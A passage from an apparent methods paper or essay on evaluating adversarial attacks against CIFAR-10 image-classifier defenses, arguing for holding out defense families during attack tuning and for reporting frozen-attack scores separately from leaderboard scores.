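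Results on the ten models support the claim that the index roughly orders adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but they can't show that it works on other defenses or that its thresholds suit them. Talluri acknowledges that the thresholds may need recalibration elsewhere and proposes separate calibration and test models for a future version. AUTO-ART also stores earlier results and uses them to decide which attacks to try first. Anyone who uses it in a held-out test should stop it from updating those stored results, or each model it tests will influence the attack on the next one.

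### Objections to holding models out

There may be too few distinct defenses to hold any out. AutoAdvExBench searched ten years of papers and found only 46 defenses that its team could run, some of them closely related. A designer with few families of related defenses can hold out one family at a time. With 12 families, a program would tune the attack 12 times, each time on 11 families, and test it on the remaining one, so every family would provide a held-out result.

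Leaving out one family at a time tests the tuning program rather than one finished attack. The 12 results are not fully independent, because any two tuning runs share ten families. The method also works only if the program starts afresh each time, which rules out tuning by hand, since a person cannot forget a defense they have studied. If this still leaves fewer than six families, the paper should report the individual results and make a narrower claim.

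Holding models out can also weaken the attack. In the example, the tuning models come from only three of the 12 families, so the designer may miss a trick they would have found by working on one of the held-out defenses. After the test, the designer can tune the attack again on all 24 models and release that version, but should state that the held-out scores are for the earlier one. The later version will probably be at least as good, but nobody will have tested it on new families.

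When the goal is to score a model's robustness, the evaluation should use every known attack, including ones tuned on that model, because leaving out an effective attack can only make the score less accurate.

A test of an attack method should estimate how well the method would work on a defense that nobody has studied yet. Suppose a frozen attack reduces a held-out model's accuracy to 52%, while an expert's tailored attack has already reduced it to 40%. The leaderboard should list 40%, but the report on the new method should give 52%, because someone who runs the method on next year's defenses won't have the expert's attack.
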